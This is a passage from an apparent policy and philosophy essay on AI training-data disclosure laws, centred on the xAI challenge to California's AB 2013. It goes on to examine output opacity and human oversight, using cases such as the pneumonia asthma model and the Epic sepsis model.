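- Under intermediate scrutiny, which covers commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
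- Under the *Zauderer* test, which comes from a 1985 case about advertising, the state can require factual and uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because people can use them to compare AI products. His example was a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win.

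xAI had argued that the information was of little value to consumers. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of it, but he left room for evidence that high-level summaries do little for important decisions. Studies like Anik and Bunt's, which measured trust but not whether people caught wrong outputs, would give both sides something to cite.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It wants strict scrutiny, and California wants the most permissive test. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's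 power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force.

The appeal concerns only the injunction, so it may leave the main constitutional claims open. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the safety practices of the largest developers.

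The case also limits what future laws can safely require. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgements, because courts are more likely to strike down a law that makes a company give opinions on a contested subject. Requiring a developer to say whether its data are biased, rather than just list its sources, would be asking for a judgement. A hospital might find that assessment more useful than anything in the current summaries, but a law requiring it would be much harder to defend in court.

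### Trade secrets, lawsuits and small developers

The trade secret argument deserves more weight than it got in March, when xAI had offered little evidence. xAI explains in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that developers spend heavily to find good data, especially data their competitors don't use. A developer might spend two years testing sources before discovering that old repair manuals make its model much better at mechanical problems. A rival that saw "repair manuals" in a public summary could copy the discovery in weeks. Developers would then have less reason to search for better data, and users would get worse models. xAI adds that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about its datasets, so the main readers of a summary would be competitors.

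Critics reply that OpenAI and Anthropic have published disclosures without apparent harm. This is a good answer to the claim that AB 2013, as companies currently apply it, destroys trade secrets. But the disclosures revealed few secrets because they said so little. If California required enough detail to help a hospital choose a model, xAI's argument would be stronger. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by the advocacy group CAIDP, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. The objection doesn't address xAI's further argument that the choice of sources is valuable even when the documents belong to someone else.

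A law can also require disclosure while protecting secrets. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the EU requires less detail for private data than for public data. Regulators could also receive details that the public doesn't see. That would help auditors, but it would help a hospital only if the regulator tested the models and published its results.

Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to keep summaries vague. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit brought by authors, and plaintiffs could use AB 2013 disclosures as evidence, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The AI Accountability Lab reports that no European summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Copyright holders would argue for stricter enforcement, since the summaries are partly meant to help them protect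 their rights. But the threat of lawsuits weakens oversight, because a company that expects copyright lawyers to study its summary will leave out details that a hospital would have used to judge whether the model suits its patients.

The burden on small developers is easier to assess because several have already published summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can publish good summaries, well-funded companies can too. The summaries for Apertus and SmolLM suggest that the paperwork is manageable. They are weaker evidence about the commercial cost, because developers who already share their work openly lose little by describing their data. A small company whose only advantage is an unusual dataset could lose much more. California's law has no exception for small companies, and it covers systems released before companies had any reason to keep records for a summary. The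 EU's rules are more lenient on both points, with shorter domain lists for small companies and exceptions for older models.

### Whom the summaries help

Both laws are most useful to rightsholders, who have no role in overseeing outputs. The EU's list of domains and its questions about crawlers and opt-outs mostly help people find out whether a developer took their work. Three of California's twelve topics concern ownership, and two concern personal or consumer information. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label, but the summaries disclose less than that. Food labels list ingredients in order of weight, while neither law requires developers to disclose how much each source contributed.

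The laws also leave out most of the systems that have caused trouble in medicine. The CT tool and the health-risk algorithm are neither general-purpose models nor generative AI, so their developers would not have to publish anything. (The AI Act has separate data rules for high-risk systems.)

The European Commission expects companies that build on a general-purpose model to use the summaries to assess how diverse the training data are and to correct for gaps. A Maltese hospital that wants a tool to summarise patients' notes could rule out a model whose developer doesn't list Maltese among the languages in the training data. If Maltese is listed, the hospital still has to test the model, because it doesn't know how much Maltese the data include or whether any of it is medical.

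Auditors and researchers can learn more from a summary because they know what to look for. For example, the template's synthetic data field requires developers to name any model on the market that generated training examples, which helps an auditor decide whether to test for subliminal learning. California requires developers to disclose only whether they used synthetic data.

Neither law requires developers to report train-test overlap. Outsiders can at best guess at it from the date of the latest data and the names of the large public datasets. Even this is difficult, because the current summaries give vague dates and omit Common Crawl versions.

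Public summaries of training data are least useful to overseers and the people affected by a decision. A loan officer who uses a chatbot to summarise applications can't tell from a list of web domains whether the chatbot has summarised a particular application wrongly. A rejected applicant probably doesn't know which model the lender used, and neither law requires the lender to say. Ordinary users can learn whether a company trains on their conversations, which matters for their privacy but doesn't help them judge an answer.

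Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detail about a dataset's contents would not solve the problem, because a list of those contents doesn't show why someone included them. For example, developers choose which pages their crawlers visit first, and research has found that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make improvised decisions look like an orderly plan, so readers don't see where someone could have chosen differently.

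Orr is right that reasons matter. If the developer of the health-risk algorithm had frankly explained why it chose costs as the label, some buyers might have questioned the choice. But he may undervalue lists of contents. A full list of domains would show that a dataset was mostly in English, and a deployer could act on that without knowing the reason. California's requirement to explain the purpose of the data provides a little of what Orr wants. The EU template's section on processing expressly excludes how developers select data to make a model more capable, which is one of the decisions he most wants to see.

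## What makes an output opaque

A loan officer who has read everything a developer published about a model's training data may still not know why the model rated one applicant a high risk. The rating is opaque if the officer cannot find out and check the reasons for it. Whether they can depends on the officer's knowledge, access and task as well as on the model.

### A relation between an output and a person

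*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything about it that matters. Zednik takes what matters to be whatever the person could cite to explain the system's behaviour, so it depends on which of the roles listed by Tomsett and colleagues the person has.

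Suppose a hospital's program puts a patient near the bottom of a waiting list because it read a blood test in the wrong units. The patient sees only "low priority". An engineer who opens the log finds the test value, the rule and the mistake within minutes, so the output is opaque to the patient but not to the engineer. The engineer would need a doctor's help to decide whether the rule itself favours the right patients.

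Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, traces the worry about opacity to the human practice of justifying decisions. People who ask why a bank refused them want reasons that would justify the refusal, not a list of the computer's operations. They expect more justification when the stakes are high, as in court, so no fixed amount of detail makes an output clear.

When developers change a model, its outputs can become opaque to someone who used to understand the system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem "update opacity." Some developers retrain their models every few weeks or months, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that a new version may replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it.

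### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity, each with its own remedy. An organisation may keep the workings of a system secret, the person examining it may lack the technical skill to understand them, or the model may be so complex that its calculations don't correspond to any reasoning a human could follow.

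*Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017) reports that the British and Dutch prison systems publish the weights of the models they use to predict reoffending. These models are logistic regressions, which give each fact about a prisoner a weight and convert the total into a probability. Publishing the weights removes secrecy and lets a reader who knows some statistics recalculate a score, but it does little on its own to help a prisoner who lacks that knowledge. *Seeing without knowing* makes the general point that people sometimes confuse being able to see a system with knowing how it works.

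Training can overcome opacity that comes from a lack of technical skill, and an organisation can sometimes make that training unnecessary by explaining the grounds for an output in plain language. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. One described a tax agency that began to refuse deductions it had often allowed by mistake. Many people rang to complain, so the agency built a tool that gave call-centre staff an explanation for each caller. The researchers could not tell whether the system behind the refusals used machine learning. Plain-language explanations require somebody to know the grounds already, so they can't help when even a model's developers don't understand its output.

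A simpler model is easier to understand, but its outputs can still be opaque. Staff at two tax agencies said they could build neural networks but often chose simpler methods, because colleagues were more willing to accept a system whose logic they could see. A police contractor predicting knife crime among gang members cut 18,000 variables to eight, after agreeing with the police on a target accuracy of about 75 percent. The result was still a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Anyone could read the list of eight variables unless the police kept it secret, but following them through all the trees to a score would be much harder.

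### The algorithm, the code and the run

Burrell's distinction concerns why people can't see the grounds of an output. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what skilled people might want to see. She identifies three things:

- The algorithm, meaning the general rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- The code, meaning how a particular program carries out those rules.
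- The run, meaning what happened on one occasion, with the actual data and hardware.

People can know which calculation a program should perform, how its code works, or what happened in a particular run without knowing the other two. Cosmologists knew which calculation two standard software packages should perform, but discovered errors in the code only when a project ran the same model in both and compared the results. Telescopes carried by balloons can have a sound program and still produce corrupt data because cosmic rays flip bits in their electronics, and only knowledge of the run would reveal this.

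In deep learning, "algorithm" can mean either the procedure that adjusts the weights during training or the procedure the trained network has learned. Developers know the first but usually not the second. Creel points out that, at least for a smaller network, someone with the weights and an image could trace every unit's response and predict the classification. They still wouldn't know why the network got the image right or how much each unit contributed.

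A record of the run may help an overseer more than the algorithm or the code, and it is also easier to provide. If a clerk typed an applicant's monthly income as 300 instead of 3,000, a record of the inputs would show the mistake, but the algorithm and the code would not. A lender can show that record to the loan officer even when the model is a deep network.

### How opacity differs from error, uncertainty and unpredictability

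Whether an output is opaque is a separate question from whether it is correct. One police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a system for predicting human trafficking. The force had very few reports of trafficking until a tip-off led an officer to look into car washes. The model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. The modeller considered these predictions badly misleading but knew exactly what had caused them.

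An output can also be uncertain without being opaque. The same modeller worked on a model for predicting car accidents, and only about 20 percent of its warnings were right. People understood this best as "a 1/5 chance of an accident here tomorrow". If the warning also listed the past accidents and road conditions it was based on, officers could check all of them and still not know whether there would be an accident.

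New York City's school admissions show the difference between opacity and unpredictability. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes how the city matches students to schools using priority rules and random numbers, in a process it does not disclose to families. If the city published the full procedure and the numbers, parents could check the result afterwards but couldn't predict the next draw. Conversely, a loan officer may learn that a system refuses nearly every self-employed applicant, and so predict its outputs well, without finding out why it refuses them.

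### Testing the definition on hard cases

A simple formula can produce opaque outputs if it is secret. Suppose a lender starts each applicant at 600 points, subtracts 2 for every percent of income spent on debts and 30 for every missed payment, and refuses anyone below 500. An applicant who spends 35 percent of their income on debts and has missed two payments scores 470. If the lender says only "refused", the applicant can't check the decision. With the formula, they might notice that one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else, and that without it they would score 500 and get the loan. Müller calls this "shallow opacity", because the institution could find out the reasons if it wanted to. For this applicant, the refusal is as impossible to check as one from a system that puzzles experts, though some people would reserve the word "opaque" for such systems.

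Anyone can download a published network, but one with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word it writes. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 220 years to check a single word, and the arithmetic wouldn't explain why the network produced that word. Its outputs are therefore opaque to almost everyone who has to act on them. This opacity may not be permanent. Zednik notes that what people can find out depends on their time, money and computing power, so better techniques for analysing networks can make more of them understandable. Publication helps because it lets outside researchers develop and test such techniques.

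The definition also covers human experts. An experienced radiologist may say that a scan looks wrong but be unable to say how she knows. If a surgeon has to act on that remark alone, it is an opaque output. If she can point to a faint patch that the surgeon can also see, the surgeon has something to check, even though neither can explain how she noticed it. Müller cites the argument that people apply a double standard when they demand explanations from machines that humans could not give. The definition avoids this double standard by treating humans and machines alike. Someone who would accept the radiologist's hunch but reject an equally opaque output from a machine needs a reason other than opacity, such as her record or the fact that she must answer for mistakes.

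A language model that writes out its reasons is the hardest case, because the reasons are easy to read but may not reflect what produced the answer. Experiments are needed to test whether they do. Even if they don't, a loan officer can sometimes use them. If the model writes that an applicant missed two payments in March, the officer can check the file and decide whether that justifies a refusal. The officer then has grounds for their own decision, which is what Müller thinks people should currently seek from explainable AI. The same reasons could be useless to an auditor who suspects discrimination, because the auditor needs to know what led the model to refuse the applicant, and true statements about missed payments might conceal it.

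### Open data and readable models

A developer can provide visible training data without clear outputs, or the other way around. The OLMo language models have public training data, but their outputs come from large neural networks. A lender, by contrast, could publish its scoring formula without disclosing the records it used to set the weights. The table compares what an overseer could check about a loan decision in each case, assuming they have the necessary skills and can run the model.

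| Question | Open data, opaque model | Readable model, undisclosed data |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training data include people like this applicant? | Yes, if the records contain the relevant details | No |
| What did the labels record, and were they accurate? | Partly, by examining the records and how people made them | No, beyond what the lender chooses to say |
| Which facts about the applicant counted, and by how much? | No, though changing one fact and running the model again gives a clue | Yes |
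| Did a mistake in the file change the result? | Yes, by correcting it and running the model again | Yes, by redoing the sum |
| Do the scores predict repayment among this lender's customers? | Only by testing | Only by testing |

A readable model can look fairer than it is if nobody can see the data behind it. Creel gives the example of defendants' risk scores that count previous arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crime, the scores will be skewed, and neither the algorithm nor the code will show the bias. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that his team left race out of its models but knew it was using convictions as a proxy label for offending. A reader who saw only the weights would find no mention of race and might conclude that the model treated every group alike.

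With open data and an opaque model, the loan officer would still not know whether, for example, self-employment led to a particular refusal. Open data is therefore more useful to a lender choosing a model, and a readable model is more useful to the officer handling individual cases.

### Keeping a system opaque to prevent gaming

Some organisations keep a system secret because they fear that people will manipulate it to get results they don't deserve. If a tax agency published the exact weights of its fraud model, a dishonest business could adjust its return until it fell just below the threshold for an audit, and honest taxpayers would bear the cost. The analytics lead at one agency was willing to publish the areas in which it modelled fraud, but worried that publishing the weights would make the model less useful. A contractor who worked on policing software feared that a gang might send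 nine people through a passport application to look for loopholes that a tenth could use.

These fears are reasonable, but Veale reports that most of the concern in the interviews was pre-emptive and did not come from experience with deployed systems. The British and Dutch prison systems publish their weights, although this doesn't prove that nobody games them. In one trial of predictive policing, the model's accuracy collapsed during the first four weeks. Nobody knew whether criminals were responding or the police had dealt with the easiest cases, and criminals could have reacted to the patrols without knowing about the model. The evidence of gaming is clearer outside the public sector. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who organised in online communities to game the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing the system to close them.

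Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold. The system must rely on imperfect stand-ins for what the organisation wants to know. The disclosure must concern something people can change, the change must be worth the effort or expense, and it must improve their result without making them more deserving. An applicant who starts paying bills on time after seeing the lender's formula doesn't meet the last condition, because they have become a better borrower. One who moves a debt into a relative's name for a month may meet all four.

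This argument justifies much less secrecy than organisations often claim. Applicants can't change a finished model's training data, its type or the goal its designers chose, so fear of gaming is no reason to hide these. Where the exact weights are open to abuse, an organisation can show them to an auditor but not the public.

The people who work with a system can game it too. At one tax agency, auditors received the model's selections but not the risk indicators behind them, because the analytics lead feared that they would investigate according to the indicators instead of the model's results. The auditors' findings also became data for later models, so a change in how they chose cases could distort those models. This is a better reason for secrecy than many, but the secrecy makes the output opaque to the person who has to act on it. An auditor who doesn't know why the model selected a business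 can't recognise a selection that rests on a clerical error. The agency could reduce both problems by revealing the indicators only after the auditor has recorded a first judgement.

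## The argument that opaque outputs defeat oversight

Critics of opaque outputs often argue that people cannot oversee what they cannot check. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To oversee a system, a person must be able to tell its wrong outputs from its right ones.
2. The output alone does not allow this.
3. Grounds that the person can check do allow it.
4. Organisations should therefore avoid opaque outputs where errors are grave.

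Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, apply this reasoning to medicine. A black box is hard to check for errors, so a flaw in it can lead to wrong diagnoses. The flaw may also endanger more patients than a single doctor's mistake would, because an automated system repeats it.

The first premise follows from one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, epistemic access. They also argue that an overseer is effective only if they are morally responsible for reducing the risk, and nobody is responsible for a risk they had no way to recognise. On this account, a radiologist who approves an output with an undetectable error is not to blame for the harm, even if the hospital has formally made her the safeguard. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion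 of control.

Some oversight is possible without telling right outputs from wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system do better together than either does alone. A radiologist can take over every child's scan without judging any of the tool's findings, so the first premise applies mainly to error detection and synergy.

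### How good an overseer has to be

Suppose a task has only two possible answers, such as "bleeding" and "no bleeding", so that an override always switches a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. The system is right with probability p. The overseer overrides wrong outputs at rate h and right outputs at rate f. Then:

accuracy with oversight = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

The first term is the share of cases in which the system was right and the overseer left it alone. The second is the share in which the system was wrong and the overseer corrected it. Oversight helps only if the total is greater than p, which simplifies to:

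h ÷ f > p ÷ (1 − p)

For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, h must be more than nine times f. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs, 900 of which are right.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| h = 0.5, f = 0.05 | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| h = 0.2, f = 0.2 | 20 | 180 | 74% |

The overseer in the second row is ten times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, yet the hospital gains only five correct answers in 1,000. The overseer in the third row can't tell right outputs from wrong ones and makes the results much worse. Such an overseer does best by never overriding anything, as long as the system is right more than half the time. If opaque outputs really leave people in this position, the sensible policy is to approve everything, which means having no oversight.

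The required ratio of h to f rises as systems become more accurate. At 99 percent accuracy, h must be more than 99 times f. But h is also likely to fall as systems improve. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is rational for people to attend to other tasks, and a long spell without bad consequences can make them careless. They also suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they can't think of a good explanation for rejecting it. Such an explanation is harder to find when the output is opaque, because there is no stated reason to disagree with.

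The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a missed bleed is far worse than an unnecessary second look. Suppose 1 percent of the tool's "no bleeding" outputs are wrong, and a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. An overseer who reviews only those outputs needs an h about five times f, instead of 99 times. They could catch half of the missed bleeds, wrongly override almost a tenth of the correct all-clears and still do more good than harm. Grave errors therefore make even mediocre oversight worthwhile, but it still has to be better than guessing. (With more than two possible answers the bar is higher, because an overseer may replace one wrong diagnosis with another.)

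### What an overseer can tell without the grounds

The second premise is true as stated, but overseers rarely have only the output. A radiologist can check a system's output against the scan, and a programmer can test code that a model wrote by running it. Neither needs to know how the system reached its output.

Overriding a good system whenever one disagrees with it has limits as a way to improve on it. If a tool is right on 90 percent of scans and a radiologist on 85 percent, substituting her answer whenever they disagree makes the final answer always hers, so accuracy falls to 85 percent. To improve on the tool, she has to be more accurate than it is or know which of its answers to doubt.

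Predictions are harder to check than findings. A doctor can't look at a patient today and see whether she will die of pneumonia, and a loan officer can't see whether an applicant will repay. By the time the outcome is known, it is too late to override the prediction. The case for checkable grounds is therefore stronger for a risk score than for a finding on a scan.

Even for predictions, though, an overseer can get help from other information. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this combination of person and system was more accurate when the person could not choose an answer outside the set. Training overseers on examples of a system's mistakes may also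 help, although Sterz and colleagues note that such measures have had inconsistent benefits.

An overseer can therefore learn which outputs to doubt without being able to check the grounds for them. But a measure of uncertainty will miss errors the system makes confidently, and the guarantee behind conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble those the developers used to calibrate it. In the 1990s, researchers working on pneumonia found an error that any such measure would probably have missed.

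### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced written rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

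The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant to decide whom to admit. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low risk scores would have withheld the care that made those scores low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients. They still judged the networks too risky for a clinical trial because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned to rate them as low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had the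 same flaw, but anyone could correct it by changing a single weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more accurate kind of readable model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which the contributions of different facts can be added together.
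- β₀ is the starting score for every patient.
- Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the score.
- Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer, and can be drawn as a heat map.

The finished model had 56 such charts, 46 for single facts and 10 for pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. As before, the asthma chart wrongly lowered the score for patients with asthma. Doctors could fix this by deleting the chart or redrawing it so that asthma raised the score.

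Other charts showed similar problems. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, they say they believe the 1990s neural network had learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based method happened not to produce rules about them. If they are right, keeping the network away from patients was a good decision.

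This strongly supports the third premise, at least for people who examine a model before a hospital uses it. It gives less support to the claim that reasons help a doctor with one patient at a time, since nobody tested that. The asthma rule was also easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors know. The same inspection might have missed a misleading pattern that seemed medically sensible.

A reader also has to know what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, but a hospital must repair it before using it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, while a hospital is deciding whether to provide that care.

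### The case for relying on tested performance

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required doctors to understand how every treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and evidence that it worked was enough to justify prescribing it. Theories about the body have also turned out to be wrong, so a persuasive explanation can be a worse guide than a record of results. On this view, a hospital should judge a tool by how often it is right about patients like its own. Insisting on explanations could lead the hospital to choose a less accurate tool and harm patients.

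Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this position into a theory they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor can justifiably believe an opaque algorithm's output if there is good evidence, from outside the algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable.

They also argue that attempts to make opaque algorithms transparent fail. Developers add a second program that displays the algorithm's workings, for example as a heat map or a decision tree. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that the display is accurate, and if the second program is also opaque, the doctor has the same difficulty trusting it as trusting the first.

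The argument works well against explanations that a separate program produces after the fact. It doesn't work against Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, because its charts are the model itself, and anyone who adds up their values gets the prediction. Durán and Jongsma mention Rudin's proposal to exclude black boxes from medicine, which relies on models of this kind. Even an inaccurate heat map can be useful if it points a radiologist to blood that she can see for herself.

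Durán and Jongsma don't claim that reliability is enough to ensure good decisions. A doctor who is justified in believing a diagnosis still has to work out what to do about it, and they accept that a reliable algorithm can have a bad influence on experts' decisions. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) quotes a passage in which Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary for establishing reliability, which seems to conflict with their main thesis.

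A common analogy for the reliability view comes from aviation. In the interview *Tze-Yun Leong* (2020), a developer of medical AI says that passengers trust a pilot to fly them safely without expecting the pilot to understand the mathematics behind the turbine blades. But a pilot has instruments that show when something is wrong, and a doctor who has to make the final decision needs an equivalent. Leong wants medical systems to come with instructions for verifying their recommendations, and thinks this is possible without making every computational step traceable.

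The best evidence for the reliability view comes from trials that measure what happens when people use a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 243 stroke patients at four centres. When software checked scans for blocked arteries and was linked to a messaging system for the treatment team, doctors began removing clots 11 minutes sooner. Researchers could measure this without knowing how the software reached its outputs, although they did not establish that the patients recovered better. The review also cites a study in which a tool that sorted scans by signs of bleeding in the head did not speed up radiologists' work. A hospital that relies on testing therefore needs to measure a tool's effects in use as well as its accuracy.

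### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported, and at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18 percent of all patients.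 In 1,000 hospital stays, the model would produce alerts for about 180 patients, of whom roughly 23 had sepsis, and miss another 47 patients with sepsis.

Part of the disagreement was over what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model can look reliable when it is tested against the wrong label, as with the health-risk algorithm that used costs to stand in for illness.

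Supporters of testing can fairly claim this case as a success, since the researchers exposed the model's weakness by comparing its scores with records, without needing to know how it worked. But by then hospitals had been using the model for up to three years. Reliability can justify trust only if somebody has established it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

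A clinician who saw the original model's list of inputs could have spotted a problem before the hospital switched the model on. The model was a form of logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds of model to interpret, but it was proprietary. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study lists its use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for its poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert prompted by the order comes too late to help. However, the list of inputs would not have shown how many patients the model missed.

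Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds together the results of many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first, and each hospital can adjust it using its own records. The 2026 study tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted the second version. The second version did better at all four, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. A hospital that insisted on the simpler model would have missed more cases or had more false alarms.

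The results still varied a great deal between health systems. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. At those settings, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients flagged had sepsis. At the University of Michigan, the study also left out 30 percent of sepsis cases because they developed within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model can't give reliable scores without one.

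The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version, tested on 31,951 hospital stays, had an AUC of 0.86 based on each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when every score counted separately. Such models are usually evaluated the first way, but the second is closer to the position of a nurse deciding what to do about the score on the screen now. Calling the model reliable therefore means little without specifying the hospital, the threshold and the decision.

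### Errors that a performance test would count as successes

Testing the pneumonia model on past patients would not have exposed the asthma rule, because asthma patients in the test data had died less often and the rule would have improved the model's score. The danger would have appeared only after hospitals began sending asthma patients home. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect data without this kind of bias. Reading the model was a much safer way to find the problem.

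Véliz and colleagues raise a related difficulty. Suppose an algorithm correctly learns that cancers are often severe in a neighbourhood with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps overestimating the severity of cancer there. Some patients have tumours removed that would never have harmed them. Nobody notices the mistake, because the patients are alive and well after surgery. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. They add that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, work differently over time as they receive new information.

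Testing is still necessary, because a readable model can have a low AUC and only a test will show it. But the asthma case refutes the view that good test results make grounds unnecessary, at least when a model's predictions will change how people are treated.

The argument's conclusion that organisations should avoid opaque outputs where errors are grave also depends on the alternative. Suppose an opaque system is right 95 percent of the time, and doctors can't improve on it. A readable system is right 92 percent of the time, but doctors who see its reasons correct half its errors. If they also wrongly override 2 percent of its right outputs, the final accuracy is 94.2 percent, and the opaque system is still better. If they override only 1 percent, the final accuracy is 95.1 percent, and the readable system is slightly better. Reasons that help overseers this much can outweigh a small accuracy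 advantage in an opaque system, but not a large one.

For the pneumonia data, using a readable model apparently wouldn't have reduced accuracy. Where a readable model would be much worse, a hospital can reasonably use an opaque one that has done well in trials, provided the hospital keeps testing the model and doesn't tell patients that a doctor is checking each output. A prediction that decides who gets treatment needs more caution, because the treatment past patients received may have affected the data.

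### Whether people hold machines to a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics expect more transparency from machines than people can provide. Nobody can inspect the neurons behind a judge's decision, and psychologists have found that people often sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their choices. If society accepts human decisions despite this, it seems unfair to reject a more accurate machine for being opaque. Zerilli and colleagues want machines to give the sort of practical reasons that people give each other, without an account of every internal step.

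This reply works against anyone who demands to know what every parameter does, but it doesn't refute the argument from oversight, which also applies to people. Hospitals make up for their staff's unexplained hunches with second opinions, professional training and records of past results. Defenders of opaque machines can ask for similar treatment, but then the machines need equally good substitutes for reasons.

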